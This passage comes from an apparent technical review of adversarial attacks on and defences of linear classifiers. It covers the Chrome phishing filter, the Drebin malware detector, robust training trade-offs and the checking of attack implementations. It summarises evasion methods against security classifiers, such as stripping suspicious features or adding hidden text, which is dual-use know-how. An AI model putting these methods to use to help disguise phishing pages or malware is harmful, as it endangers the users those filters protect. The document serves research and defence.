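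They then edited 100 real phishing pages from PhishTank, a public site that tracks them, and all 100 got past the filter in the latest version of Chrome. They tested adding features typical of legitimate pages and removing suspicious ones. Removing suspicious features worked on every page and took at most five removals. On one page, changing four terms lowered the predicted probability of phishing from 0.9986 to 0.4591. This corresponds to a fall in the score from 6.57 to −0.16, an average of about 1.7 per term.

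A page that scored below 0.5 also avoided a second check, because Chrome queried Google's servers only about pages that the local classifier flagged as suspicious. The lists of known sites still offered some protection, since Google could add the page's address if it found the page another way.

Liang and colleagues argue that a phisher who knows the classifier's features can disguise a page without spoiling its appearance or usefulness, because a page can contain text that visitors don't see. They were replying to Google's developers, who had argued that phishers couldn't do this when discussing a separate classifier on their servers. Liang and colleagues also considered several ways to hide the model better, such as closing the source code or making it harder to read, and concluded that these would only increase the work needed to recover it.

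Attacks that don't rely on a recovered model may do much less damage. In *SpacePhish*, Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022) tried easy, realistic edits on a range of machine-learning phishing detectors and found that performance fell by 3% to 10%. They describe some detectors as immune to the most realistic attacks, based on a statistical test with a p-value of 0.22. That result shows no clear effect but doesn't rule out a small one.

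### Android malware and capped weights

Drebin, a malware detector designed to run on an Android phone, is a linear support vector machine. Its yes/no features record whether an app contains, for example, a request for permission to send text messages, a call to a sensitive system function or a network address. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, attacked a laboratory version of Drebin.

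They considered two attackers. The weaker one could only add features, for instance by requesting extra permissions or inserting code that never runs. The stronger one could also remove features from the app's code, but not from its manifest, the file that lists its permissions and components, because removing a permission would stop part of the app from working. Removing features from the code is also difficult, because hiding a call to a system function may require adding other calls that look just as suspicious, and one mistake can stop the app from running.

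The attackers also differed in what they knew. Some knew nothing about the detector and ran the malware through DexGuard, a commercial tool that makes apps hard to read. Others knew the features and had similar data, or could also train a substitute model, and the strongest knew the real weights. An attacker who knew only the features and had similar data estimated each weight as

(share of malicious apps with the feature) − (share of legitimate apps with the feature).

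This is the difference between the class averages, which is also the direction the nearest centroid classifier uses. An attack based on it works better the more closely the detector's weights point in that direction.

To defend Drebin, Demontis, Melis and colleagues trained it as before but required every weight to stay between a lower and an upper limit. Flipping K features can't lower the score by more than the sum of the K largest absolute weights, so if no weight exceeds c in absolute value, the fall is at most Kc. The attacker must then flip at least

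score / c

features. Suppose a malicious app has a score of 1.5 and the two most useful edits lower it by 1.0 and 0.6. Two edits are enough to evade the detector. If retraining with a cap of 0.2 leaves the app with a score of 1.2, the attacker needs at least six. The cap usually lowers the scores of malicious apps too, so a defender has to compare the cap with the new scores to see how much it helps.

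The limits on weights can differ between features. If attackers can add a feature but can't remove it, only a large negative weight on it is dangerous. Demontis, Melis and colleagues chose the limits by maximising accuracy plus a multiple of the average accuracy under attacks that changed from one feature up to a chosen maximum.

They report that the capped detector, Sec-SVM, withstood attacks better than both Drebin and earlier methods of spreading the weights, but detected slightly less malware when there was no attack. It also gave some protection against DexGuard, which doesn't target the detector. They argue that the cap is useful even if evasion remains possible, because an attacker who has to change many features will often break the app before getting it past the detector.

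The study leaves out attackers who defeat this kind of analysis completely, for example by encrypting the harmful code and decrypting it only when the app runs. Drebin analyses an app without running it, so it can't inspect such code. Demontis, Melis and colleagues argue that these methods often leave traces, which a defender could use to send the app to a system that monitors it as it runs.

### Sparse or evenly spread weights?

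The cap on weights works by making the detector rely on many features, whereas the Lasso removes features from the model. Suppose two filters with 100 features both give a spam message a score of 2. The sparse filter has four weights of size 1 and 96 of zero, while the even filter has 100 weights of size 0.1. The table shows the smallest change that brings the message to the boundary if features can take any value.

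| How the budget measures the change | Sparse filter | Even filter |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute changes (ℓ1) | 2 | 20 |
| Straight-line length (ℓ2) | 1 | 2 |
| Largest single change (ℓ∞) | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Whether the even or the sparse filter is safer depends on the attack. An attacker who edits a few features heavily needs ten times as large a budget against the even filter as against the sparse one, while an attacker who changes every feature slightly needs two and a half times as large a budget against the sparse filter as against the even one.

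Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, tested this on laboratory filters with an attacker who knew the weights. They trained support vector machines with five different penalties. Three used the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms of the weights, and a fourth, the elastic net, combined ℓ1 with squared ℓ2. The fifth was their own octagonal penalty,

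(1 − ρ)‖w‖₁ + ρ‖w‖∞,

where ρ is between 0 and 1. The ℓ1 part sets some weights to zero, which makes the filter faster and easier to interpret, and the ℓ∞ part limits the largest weight.

The spam filters used 200 yes/no word features, and the attacker could add or remove words. The filters for malicious PDF files used counts of 114 keywords, and the attacker could only increase the counts, because deleting keywords can break the file. Each model was trained on 500 examples and tested on another 500, and this was repeated five times. In both applications, the model trained with the ℓ∞ penalty lost performance most slowly as the attacker changed more features. The octagonal penalty gave reasonable security with many more weights at zero.

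They also altered images of the digit 9 so that the models would classify them as 8s. When the attacker had an ℓ1 budget, the ℓ∞ and octagonal penalties again gave the more secure models. With an ℓ2 budget, which favours small changes to many pixels, the ℓ2 penalty and the elastic net did better. These results agree with the rule from adversarial training that the right penalty is the dual of the norm that limits the attacker. However, the digit comparison rests on one example image, so it is weak evidence for the rule.

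A defender might want a single number for how evenly a model spreads its weights. Demontis, Russu and colleagues use

evenness = ‖w‖₁ / (d × ‖w‖∞),

where d is the number of features. It equals 1 when all the weights have the same size and 1/d when only one weight isn't zero. The sparse filter above has an evenness of 0.04 and the even filter has 1. On the PDF files, this measure gave the wrong ranking, because the octagonal model had less even weights than the ordinary support vector machine but was more secure. The attacker could only add keywords, so only the negative weights mattered, whereas the measure counts all of them.

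Spammers and malware writers usually want to change as few words or functions as possible, so evenly spread weights are generally the better choice for a filter. But spreading the weights evenly helps mainly against attackers who know which weights are largest. In Lowd and Meek's tests, naive Bayes had fewer extreme weights than logistic regression. It was much harder to evade for a spammer who could query the filter, but slightly easier for one who guessed.

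Even weights also lose their advantage when an attacker can make many edits as easily as a few. A spammer who pastes in a page of ordinary text adds dozens of good words at once, and a phisher can add hidden text. If an attacker could flip all 100 features in the example in their favour, the even filter's score would fall by 10 and the sparse filter's by only 4. Liang and colleagues similarly argue that, in Chrome, spreading the weights wouldn't stop an attacker who has recovered enough of the model.

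### Does removing features make a model safer?

Defenders often remove features to make a model faster or more accurate on new data. *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection* (Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) describes two earlier studies, one led by Biggio and one by Zhang, which concluded that removing features makes evasion easier because the attacker needs fewer edits. Bao and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, mainly because they measure the attack differently.

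Researchers trained logistic regression with a Lasso penalty on three datasets: handwritten 7s and 9s, ransomware (malware that holds a victim's files hostage) and malicious PDF files. They varied the penalty to produce models with different numbers of features, then used full knowledge of the weights to look for the smallest successful attack on each model. On the digits, reducing the model from 784 features to 10 cut the attack's ℓ1 size to about a third. The ℓ2 size was stable except in the smallest model, where it fell.

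Bao and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair to the smaller model, because a change of the same size is proportionally larger when there are fewer features. They divide the size of the attack by f^(1/p), where f is the number of features and p is the order of the norm. If all the features lie between 0 and 1, the result is the attack's size as a fraction of the largest possible change. They report that on this measure the model with 10 features was 4 times as hard to attack as the full one under ℓ1, 7 times under ℓ2 and 10 times under ℓ∞.

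The ℓ1 figures are inconsistent. Dividing by the number of features favours the smaller model by a factor of 78.4, so a fall to a third would become a 26-fold increase, not a fourfold one. The division doesn't affect the ℓ∞ result, because f^(1/∞) = 1. This result also matches the theory, since removing features tends to reduce the sum of the absolute weights.

For ℓ1 attacks, whether a small or a large filter seems easier to evade depends on whether changes are measured in absolute terms or relative to the size of the filter's vocabulary. If a spammer has to change three words to evade a small filter and nine to evade a large one, the small filter is easier to evade, even if three words are a larger share of its vocabulary. The relative measure matters only if larger relative changes are easier to notice.

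Bao and colleagues claim that removing features makes attacked inputs easier to detect. They found that the statistical distance between attacked inputs and the training data grew rapidly as they removed features. But the distance between unaltered test inputs and the training data grew at about the same rate, so the ratio between the two distances hardly changed. This is weak evidence for their claim, because a detector would have to distinguish attacked inputs from ordinary variation.

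Removing features also reduced accuracy. A single security score combined the relative measures for the three norms. On the digits, the model with 10 features had five times the score of the full model but was about 4.5% less accurate. The model with 100 features had twice the full model's score and was about 1.5% less accurate. For ransomware, using only 10 features multiplied the score by 3.5 and reduced accuracy by about 6%.

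Bao and colleagues also suggest removing only the features that indicate harmless behaviour. This could be more useful for malware detection, where adding features is easier than removing them. If no feature has a negative weight, adding features can't lower the score, so an attacker who can't remove anything can't evade the detector. The defender loses whatever accuracy the removed features provided, and the defence wouldn't stop attacks like the one on Chrome, in which removing a few suspicious features was enough.

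### What has replaced these filters?

Google has since added a convolutional neural network that classifies images to Chrome's phishing detector. In *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*, Miao, Feng and colleagues (2023) found that they could bypass it completely with pages that still looked convincing to people. Replacing a linear model with a neural network didn't solve the problem on its own, because an attacker could still examine the model on their own computer and test pages against it before publishing them.

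Researchers have proposed many deep networks for detecting Android malware, and *Benchmarking Android Malware Detection* (2025) compares traditional methods with them. Linear detectors are still used for teaching and testing. For example, *Android Malware Detection*, a tutorial for the SecML software library, shows how to attack a linear support vector machine trained on 12,000 harmless and 550 malicious apps from the Drebin data. According to the tutorial, this model is a common choice because it performs well and its decisions are easy to interpret.

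In the tests on tabular data described earlier, logistic regression was often more vulnerable than neural networks in TabAttackBench but less vulnerable in Kireev and colleagues' payment-fraud tests, so those results don't show that neural networks are consistently safer either.

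## What does robustness cost in accuracy and in data?

Sec-SVM, the malware detector with capped weights, withstood attacks better than Drebin but caught slightly less malware when nobody attacked it. A better defence might avoid some such losses, but others are unavoidable because the most accurate predictions rely on evidence that an attacker can reverse. To tell the two apart, researchers assume a simple distribution for the data and calculate the lowest clean and robust error that any model could reach.

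### Two normally distributed classes

Suppose the two classes are equally common and every feature has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The average input is μ in class +1 and −μ in class −1. A linear classifier with weights w and no intercept then has normally distributed margins, with mean w·μ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. Since an attacker can lower every margin by ε‖w‖*,

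robust error = Φ((ε‖w‖* − w·μ)/(σ‖w‖₂)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Setting ε to zero gives the clean error. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) gives a version of this formula for ℓ∞ attacks that allows an intercept, correlated features and classes of unequal size.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the clean error is lowest when w = μ. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the best weights instead maximise (w·μ − ε‖w‖₁)/‖w‖₂. A weight of the right sign on feature i adds |wᵢ|(|μᵢ| − ε) to the numerator. If |μᵢ| is below ε, this is negative and the weight should be zero. The remaining features count as if their means were closer to zero by ε, so the best weights are

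wᵢ = sign(μᵢ) × max(|μᵢ| − ε, 0).

Statisticians call this operation soft-thresholding.

For example, suppose one strong feature has a mean of 1 and a hundred weak features each have a mean of 0.1, with σ = 1 and ε = 0.2. The weak features together carry as much evidence as the strong one, but the attacker can shift each weak mean from 0.1 to −0.1. In the table, the strong feature has a weight of 1 and the weight on the weak features varies.

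| Weight on each weak feature | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (most accurate) | 7.9% | 55.6% |
| 0.05 | 9.0% | 39.4% |
| 0.02 | 12.0% | 27.8% |
| 0 (most robust) | 15.9% | 21.2% |

The classifier that is most accurate on unperturbed inputs does worse than random guessing under attack. Robustness is greatest when the classifier ignores the weak features, but this doubles its error on unperturbed inputs.

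Accuracy and robustness conflict much less when the attacker is weaker. At ε = 0.05, the weak features remain correlated with the correct label after the attack, so the most robust classifier still uses them but gives them less weight. Its clean error is 8.8% and its robust error is 14.2%, compared with 7.9% and 15.3% for the most accurate classifier.

Whether the most robust classifier uses a feature depends on the feature's mean, not its noise. If each feature has its own noise level σᵢ, the best weight is the soft-thresholded mean divided by σᵢ². A classifier using only a feature with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.02 would misclassify about one input in 3.5 million. But an attacker with a budget of 0.2 can reverse the feature's sign, so the most robust classifier gives it zero weight.

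### Would a more complicated classifier avoid the conflict?

A nonlinear classifier would not do better in this example. The attacker can move every input of a class by the same amount, shifting each feature's mean towards zero by ε, or to zero if that is nearer. The two classes are still normally distributed, with the soft-thresholded means. No classifier can label these shifted inputs with an error below Φ(−0.8), or 21.2%, and the linear classifier that uses only the strong feature has exactly this error against the best attack. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* also proves that no nonlinear classifier does better than the best linear one when the classes differ in size.

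*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) made the conflict well known with a similar example. The first feature equals the true label, +1 or −1, with probability q. Every other feature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is small. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η can reverse the means of all the other features but can't flip the first.

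Let q be 0.95. After the attack, an input of class +1 with a correct first feature looks exactly like an unaltered input of class −1 with a misleading first feature. An accurate classifier has learned to trust the weak features in such cases, so it answers −1. The inputs with a misleading first feature make up only 5% of the data, so a classifier with clean error δ can be wrong on at most a fraction δ/0.05 of them. Working through both values of the first feature gives

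robust accuracy ≤ δ × q/(1 − q) = 19δ.

With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, a classifier that adds up the weak features has a clean error of 0.13%. Its robust accuracy at a budget of 0.06 therefore can't exceed 2.6%. A classifier that reads only the first feature has an error of 5% with or without the attack. The bound on robust accuracy doesn't require the classifier to be linear.

A feature that resists attack may be unreliable for other reasons. If the strong feature in the first example were the background of a photograph, which happens to match the label in the training data, the most robust classifier would rely on it completely and might fail on photographs taken elsewhere. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) studied this risk for linear classifiers on normally distributed features. As a simpler substitute for adversarial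 training, Wang, Pan and Wang trained one classifier, attacked its training data and trained a second classifier on the result. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the second classifier relied less on the misleading feature when that feature was moderately correlated with the label. When the correlation was very strong, it did so only if the genuine feature separated the classes more clearly than the misleading one.

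### When the same classifier is best at both

Soft-thresholding changes the direction of the weights only if the non-zero means differ in size. When they are all equally large, it shrinks them equally, so the most accurate classifier is also the most robust one.

With an ℓ2 budget, the two always coincide for equally common classes with the same independent noise in every feature. The dual norm is then ‖w‖₂, so the robust error becomes

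Φ(ε/σ − w·μ/(σ‖w‖₂)).

The attack adds ε/σ whatever the weights are, so w = μ remains the best choice. In the example with one strong and a hundred weak features, an ℓ2 budget of 0.2 raises the error of the most accurate classifier only from 7.9% to 11.2%.

Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, prove that no classifier of any kind can beat this one when ε is smaller than ‖μ‖₂. When ε is larger, the attacker can make the two classes indistinguishable.

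They also show that the conflict returns when one class is rarer than the other. The weights can stay the same, but the classifier should predict the rarer class only when μ·x exceeds

½ ln((1 − π)/π) / (1 − ε/‖μ‖₂),

where π is the rarer class's share of the data and σ is 1. An attack in effect moves the classes closer together, and the harder they are to tell apart, the more a classifier should favour the common one. The table uses values from one of their plots, ‖μ‖₂ = 1, π = 0.2 and ε = 0.5.

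| Rule | Clean error | Robust error | Rare class missed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.69 (most accurate) | 11.2% | 20.8% | 38% |
| Threshold 1.39 (most robust) | 13.7% | 18.6% | 65% |
| Always predict the common class | 20% | 20% | 100% |

Under attack, the most accurate rule does worse than a rule that ignores the input. The most robust rule does better than both, but it misses 65% of rare-class cases, up from 38%. If the rare class were fraud or disease, that increase would matter more than the rise of 2.5 percentage points in overall error.

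With three classes, a slight change in how common each class is can make the best classifier under attack stop predicting one of them. Suppose the class averages lie on a line and the classifier assigns an interval of that line to each class. If the middle interval is narrower than 2ε, an attacker can push any input out of it, so predicting the middle class gains nothing under attack. Dobriban and colleagues prove that the best classifier of this form either gives the middle class an interval wider than 2ε or never predicts it.

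### The conflict in linear regression

Scaling all the weights down leaves a classifier's decisions unchanged, but it changes a regression model's predictions. That creates a conflict even under an ℓ2 attack. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, study independent normal features with variance 1 and outcomes equal to w₀·x plus normal noise of variance σ². The clean error of a model with weights w is

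C = σ² + ‖w − w₀‖₂².

The mean absolute value of a normal residual is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so the worst-case formula derived earlier becomes

robust error = C + 2√(2/π) ε‖w‖₂√C + ε²‖w‖₂².

They prove that the models with the best trade-offs between clean and robust error are all scaled-down copies of the true weights w₀. The table shows several for ‖w₀‖₂ = 1, σ = 1 and ε = 0.5.

| Fraction of the true weights kept | Clean squared error | Robust squared error |
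|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.9 | 1.01 | 1.93 |
| 0.7 | 1.09 | 1.80 |
| 0.52 (most robust) | 1.23 | 1.76 |

Clean error and robust error conflict for every positive ε, but the first steps towards robustness add little clean error. Shrinking the weights by a small fraction t adds only t² to the clean error here, while the robust error falls roughly in proportion to t. In the last steps, as the weights shrink from 0.7 to 0.52 of their original size, the clean error rises by 0.14 and the robust error falls by only 0.04.

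In a follow-up to their work on early stopping, Scetbon and Dohmatob allow any attack norm and any covariance between the features, still assuming normal features and a linear relationship with normal noise. They ask how much clean error a model must accept before it can come within a constant factor of the lowest possible robust error. Their answer uses the weights that minimise

(clean error of w) + ε²‖w‖*².

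If these weights are already accurate enough for the purpose, requiring more robustness involves no further trade-off, up to that constant factor. Scetbon and Dohmatob call this a "free lunch".

For an ℓ2 attack on uncorrelated features, each of these weights is the true weight multiplied by v/(v + ε²), where v is the feature's variance. The model therefore loses a fraction (ε²/(v + ε²))² of the variation that the feature explains. This loss is 0.01% when ε is a tenth of the feature's standard deviation, 25% when they are equal and 81% when ε is three times as large. Robustness reduces accuracy very little if the outcome depends on features that vary much more than the attacker can change them. In the regression example above, the rule multiplies the true weights by 0.8 and gives a robust error of 1.85, about 5% above the minimum.

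An ℓ∞ attack can increase error far more when the outcome depends on many features. Suppose the outcome is the sum of 1,000 out of 10,000 uncorrelated features, each with a standard deviation of 0.01, and there is no noise. A model with the true weights has zero error without an attack. But an attacker who changes each feature by 0.001, a tenth of its standard deviation, can move the prediction by 1, which gives a squared error of 1. A model that always predicts zero has a mean squared error of 0.1 with or without the attack. Halving each true weight still gives an error of 0.40 under attack. Scetbon and Dohmatob prove that, in large problems of this type, no model can be both close to the true model and close to the lowest possible error under attack.

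### How much of the conflict comes from using a linear model?

When a linear model is too simple for the task, as with the earlier images of vertical and horizontal lines, a more complex model can reduce the conflict between robustness and accuracy.

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, allow any classifier and compare the one with the lowest robust error to the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible clean error. Within any bounded region of inputs, the areas that the two assign to a class differ by a distance of at most a constant times √ε, or at most a constant times ε if the Bayes classifier's boundary is smooth. These bounds hold for attacks measured in any norm. They require continuous class densities whose difference, near the Bayes boundary, grows at least in proportion to the distance from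 it.

The accuracy in their title means this distance, not an error rate. For a smooth boundary, the added clean error within the region should be smaller still, of order ε², because both labels are nearly equally likely for inputs between the two boundaries. The first example in this section roughly fits this pattern. The most robust classifier's clean error exceeds the minimum by 1.0 percentage point at ε = 0.05 and by 0.2 points at ε = 0.025.

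That example also shows the limits of the theorem. Its Bayes boundary is flat, so the stronger bound applies, yet the clean error doubles at ε = 0.2. The bound's constant depends on the data and typically grows with the number of features, so the bound can allow a large change even at a small ε when there are many weak features.

Morris and colleagues present their result as a complement to earlier work on restricted models, in which they include the work of Tsipras and colleagues. The conflict that Tsipras and colleagues found holds for every classifier, as the argument above shows, although Morris and colleagues describe it as one over all linear classifiers. The new theorem doesn't cover it because the first feature takes only two values and so has no continuous density. Nakkiran, whom they also cite, gives a better example of a conflict caused by restricting the model. He shows that for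 a particular classification problem, no linear classifier can have both low clean error and low robust error, and he attributes the loss of accuracy to the simplicity of the models.

More flexible models can need far more data. With finite data, Morris and colleagues' guarantee may need as many as 1/ε^(3d) examples for d features, which is 10³⁰ for ten features and ε = 0.1. Even their rough estimate of the minimum, enough examples to land in every region of width ε, is about 23 billion. A linear model restricts the choice of boundary, but it can learn that boundary from far fewer examples.

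### How many examples does robustness need?

Learning a robust classifier can take more data even when accuracy and robustness don't conflict. In one example, each of 10,000 features is the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 6. The means are equal, so the same classifier is best for both accuracy and robustness, and its error is practically zero even against attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. A learner who doesn't know the means can multiply each training example by its label, average the results and use the averages as weights. The table shows typical errors, calculated from the Gaussian formula.

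| Training examples | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | below 0.01% | 80% |
| 10 | below 0.01% | 14% |
| 20 | below 0.01% | 0.1% |

Each estimated weight is 1 plus a random error with a standard deviation of 6/√n, where n is the number of training examples. These errors largely cancel on unaltered inputs, but they add up under attack because the attacker gains from the absolute size of every weight. To prevent this, n must grow in proportion to ε²σ². One example is enough for an accurate classifier as long as σ grows no faster than the fourth root of the number of features. At that limit, the number of examples needed for robustness grows as the square root of the number of features.

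Schmidt and colleagues studied this setting in 2018, with equally common classes and a μ whose length is about the square root of the number of features. According to Dobriban and colleagues, the 2018 work showed that a classifier built from a single example can be highly accurate but have low robust accuracy. Scetbon and Dohmatob also credit Schmidt and colleagues with explicit lower bounds on the amount of data needed.

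The number of features also affects more general guarantees, which don't assume normally distributed data. One standard method bounds the gap between training and test loss by measuring how well a set of models can fit random labels. If training keeps ‖w‖₂ at or below W, the attack term ε‖w‖₁ can be as large as εW√d, where d is the number of features. This adds at most about 0.4εW√(d/n) to the measure. If training keeps ‖w‖₁ at or below W instead, it adds at most about 0.4εW/√n. For 784-pixel images, the first limit is 28 times the second. This is another reason to penalise the ℓ1 norm when defending against ℓ∞ attacks with limited data, although a weak guarantee doesn't prove that a particular model will do badly.

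The choice of loss can also waste data. *Tail Geometry and Statistical Efficiency of Adversarial Ramp Fitting* (Wang, Wang and Chen, 2026) examines data in which a few features carry all the signal and the rest are low-variance noise. Under an ℓ2 attack, the ideal classifier ignores the noise features, but a classifier fitted to a finite sample gives them some weight. The paper's ramp loss falls linearly from 1 to 0 as the worst-case margin rises from 0 to a chosen limit. The loss is flat outside that range, so only examples with margins inside it affect small adjustments to the weights.

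Wang, Wang and Chen compare this with the simple average of label-multiplied examples, which uses all the data. If a quarter of the examples fall in the window, the random weights on the noise features have at least four times the variance they have under simple averaging. In the paper's main test case, the factor is close to 30. The absolute error can still be very small, because it approaches zero as the noise features' variance shrinks. The theorem assumes a fixed number of features, a large sample, equal noise in the signal features and an almost exact minimum of the training loss. A wide enough window can reverse the comparison. Logistic loss has no flat parts, so these figures don't apply to logistic regression.

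### When more data raises the clean error

Adversarial training can lose accuracy on unaltered inputs as it gets more data. This can happen in the example with one strong and a hundred weak features, where σ is 1 and ε is 0.2. A simple form of adversarial training uses the negative margin as its loss and limits ‖w‖₂. To solve it, we multiply each input by its label, average the products, and soft-threshold the averages at ε. The results below are approximate and hold the strong feature's weight at its average value.

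| Training examples | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 18.2% | 47.8% |
| 100 | 14.8% | 25.6% |
| 200 | 15.4% | 22.4% |
| Unlimited | 15.9% | 21.2% |

With 100 examples, some weak features' averages exceed 0.2 by chance, nearly always with the right sign. The classifier keeps those features, and they help on unaltered inputs. With more data, the averages settle near 0.1 and the classifier drops the features. Adding data keeps lowering robust error, which the training aims to reduce, but clean error falls to a minimum and then rises towards 15.9%. Dobriban and colleagues cite two earlier studies of linear models, on normally distributed and yes/no data, that concluded more data may increase the generalisation gap, which is how far a model's performance on new inputs falls behind its point of comparison.

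Javanmard and colleagues find a related effect in linear regression under ℓ2 attacks. When there are fewer training examples than features, adversarial training with a small or moderate budget reduces the clean error. Ordinary training fits the noise in this case, and adversarial training helps by shrinking the weights, as a ridge penalty does. With ten examples per feature, the benefit almost disappears, and increasing the training budget soon raises the clean error. Someone who tests on a small dataset could therefore conclude that robustness improves accuracy, even if it would reduce accuracy with a larger sample.

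### Exact learning curves for large models

These regression results assume that the number of examples n and the number of features p both grow without limit while their ratio stays fixed. In that limit, the random details of individual training sets average out, so Javanmard and colleagues can find the clean and robust error by solving an optimisation problem with only five variables. Their predictions closely matched simulations with 1,000 features. As n/p grows, adversarial training with a suitable budget approaches the best possible combinations of clean and robust error.

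The same theory describes how error changes as a model gains features. In ordinary regression, the clean error peaks when the number of features is close to the number of examples, then falls again, which is known as double descent. Adversarial training keeps this pattern, but a larger training budget moves the peak to a higher number of features per example. In Javanmard and colleagues' model, the lowest error still occurs before the peak.

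Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, tracks the error throughout training as well as at the end. The analysis covers least squares and logistic regression on two normally distributed classes, under an ℓ2 attack. Training uses stochastic gradient descent, adjusting the weights after each example and using each example only once. As the number of features grows, the robust error at each stage approaches a fixed curve given by a system of differential equations. The classes may have different covariances, provided the same set of directions describes the variation in both.

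For least squares with a single class and no noise in the outcomes, Sabelli proves that no constant step size guarantees steady progress towards the most robust weights. Ordinary training avoids this problem because its best weights fit every example exactly, so the adjustments shrink to zero as training approaches them. The most robust weights are smaller than the true ones and leave errors on individual examples, so each new example still moves the weights away. Robust training behaves, up to constant factors, like ordinary least squares with a step size and a ridge penalty that change during training. If it converges, the final weights solve a ridge regression whose penalty depends partly on the step size, so two defenders with the same data and attack budget can end up with different models if they use different step sizes.

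## Why are linear models a baseline for robustness research?

A linear model lets researchers check methods that they can't fully check on a neural network. The best attack has a formula, so they can tell whether attack software finds it. Robust error can be computed exactly, so a defence can't look strong because the attack was weak. Adversarial training is convex, so if the worst-case loss is still high after training has converged, the cause is the data, the attack budget or the linear form, not the optimiser. This applies only to the loss, because the weights with the lowest loss don't always give the fewest errors.

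### Checking an attack against the formula

Projected gradient descent is the usual iterative attack on neural networks, and *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used it for adversarial training. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the attack starts from a random point within ε of the original input and moves every feature by a fixed step in whichever direction raises the loss. It then pulls back any feature that has gone beyond the budget, recomputes the gradient and repeats. In two-class logistic regression, the signs of the gradient never change, so the attack should end with every feature moved by the full ε.

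For the three-feature model with weights (3, −2, 1), a score of 2 and a budget of 0.1, the formula gives a lowest possible score of 1.40. Suppose the random start changes the features by (+0.06, −0.04, +0.02).

| Version of the attack | Final change | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| No random start, ten steps of 0.01 | (−0.10, +0.10, −0.10) | 1.40 |
| Random start, ten steps of 0.01 | (−0.04, +0.06, −0.08) | 1.68 |
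| Random start, ten steps of 0.02 | (−0.10, +0.10, −0.10) | 1.40 |
| Random start, ten steps of 0.02, budget not enforced | (−0.14, +0.16, −0.18) | 1.08 |

A score above 1.40 means the attack is too weak, and a score below it means the attack has exceeded its budget. The second version is too weak because its steps add up to 0.1, while a feature that starts on the wrong side may need to move up to 0.2. Averaged over random starts, it achieves three quarters of the possible fall in score.

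The tester should compare scores input by input, because a faulty attack can produce the same error rate as the best attack. At a budget of 0.15, for example, the best attack and one with three quarters of its strength fool the same three of the ten test inputs used earlier.

TabAttackBench describes the second version, which starts at a random point and takes ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. But some of the input changes it reports for attacks on logistic regression exceed the budget, as noted earlier, so the software probably didn't match this description.

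The formula also shows that an attack in the same benchmark failed. The Carlini and Wagner attack looks for a small successful change by minimising the size of the change plus a penalty for leaving the prediction as it was. Against logistic regression on two datasets, including phoneme, it altered no features. A correctly classified input needs a change of at least |score|/‖w‖₂ to be misclassified, so the attack failed on the 71% of phoneme records that the model had classified correctly beforehand. He et al. instead present the distance of zero on phoneme as a sign that the attack is good at finding small changes.

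Another useful test is to multiply w and b by ten. This leaves every distance to the boundary the same, but raises the example's score to 20 and its probability to 0.999999998. In single precision, that rounds to exactly 1. If the software calculates the gradient from the rounded probability, the gradient is zero and the attack never changes the input, so the model appears perfectly robust. Calculating the gradient directly from the score avoids the problem. In a network, a tester could easily mistake the same fault for a successful defence.

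### Linear steps in attacks on networks

Close to an input x, a network's score is approximately

score(x + δ) ≈ score(x) + g·δ,

where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the features. This has the same form as a linear model, with g in place of w. Balda and colleagues show that two well-known attacks follow from it. Lowering the approximate margin as far as possible within an ℓ∞ budget gives the fast gradient sign method. Finding the shortest change that brings the approximate score to zero gives DeepFool's step, which under ℓ2 is

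δ = −score(x) × g / ‖g‖₂².

An attack on a two-class linear model needs only one step because the gradient of the model's score with respect to the input is the same everywhere. In a neural network, this gradient changes as the input moves, so attacks recompute it after each step. Projected gradient descent repeatedly steps in the direction given by the gradient's sign, and DeepFool repeatedly steps to the estimated decision boundary until the prediction changes.

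To see how DeepFool works on a curved boundary, suppose the score is x₁² + x₂² − 1. The boundary is a circle of radius 1, and the input (2, 0) is a distance of 1 outside it.

| Step | Input | Score | Length of gradient | Length of step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 2 | (1.25, 0) | 0.5625 | 2.5 | 0.225 |
| 3 | (1.025, 0) | 0.0506 | 2.05 | 0.0247 |

After three steps the total change is 0.9997, and DeepFool's final multiplication by 1.02 takes the input across the boundary.

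DeepFool does worse when it starts inside the circle. At (0.5, 0) the score is −0.75 and the gradient has length 1, so the first step is again 0.75. This moves the input to (1.25, 0), well past the boundary, and DeepFool stops because the prediction has changed. The true distance to the boundary is only 0.5, so a tester would overestimate the model's robustness on this input by at least 50%.

Balda and colleagues suggest measuring a network's robustness by dividing the margin at each input by the dual norm of its gradient, then averaging over inputs. For a two-class linear model, this is exactly the average distance to the boundary. In the circle example, the ratio is 0.75 for both inputs, although their true distances are 1 and 0.5. The measure is quick to compute, but on a network it can overestimate or underestimate the distance.

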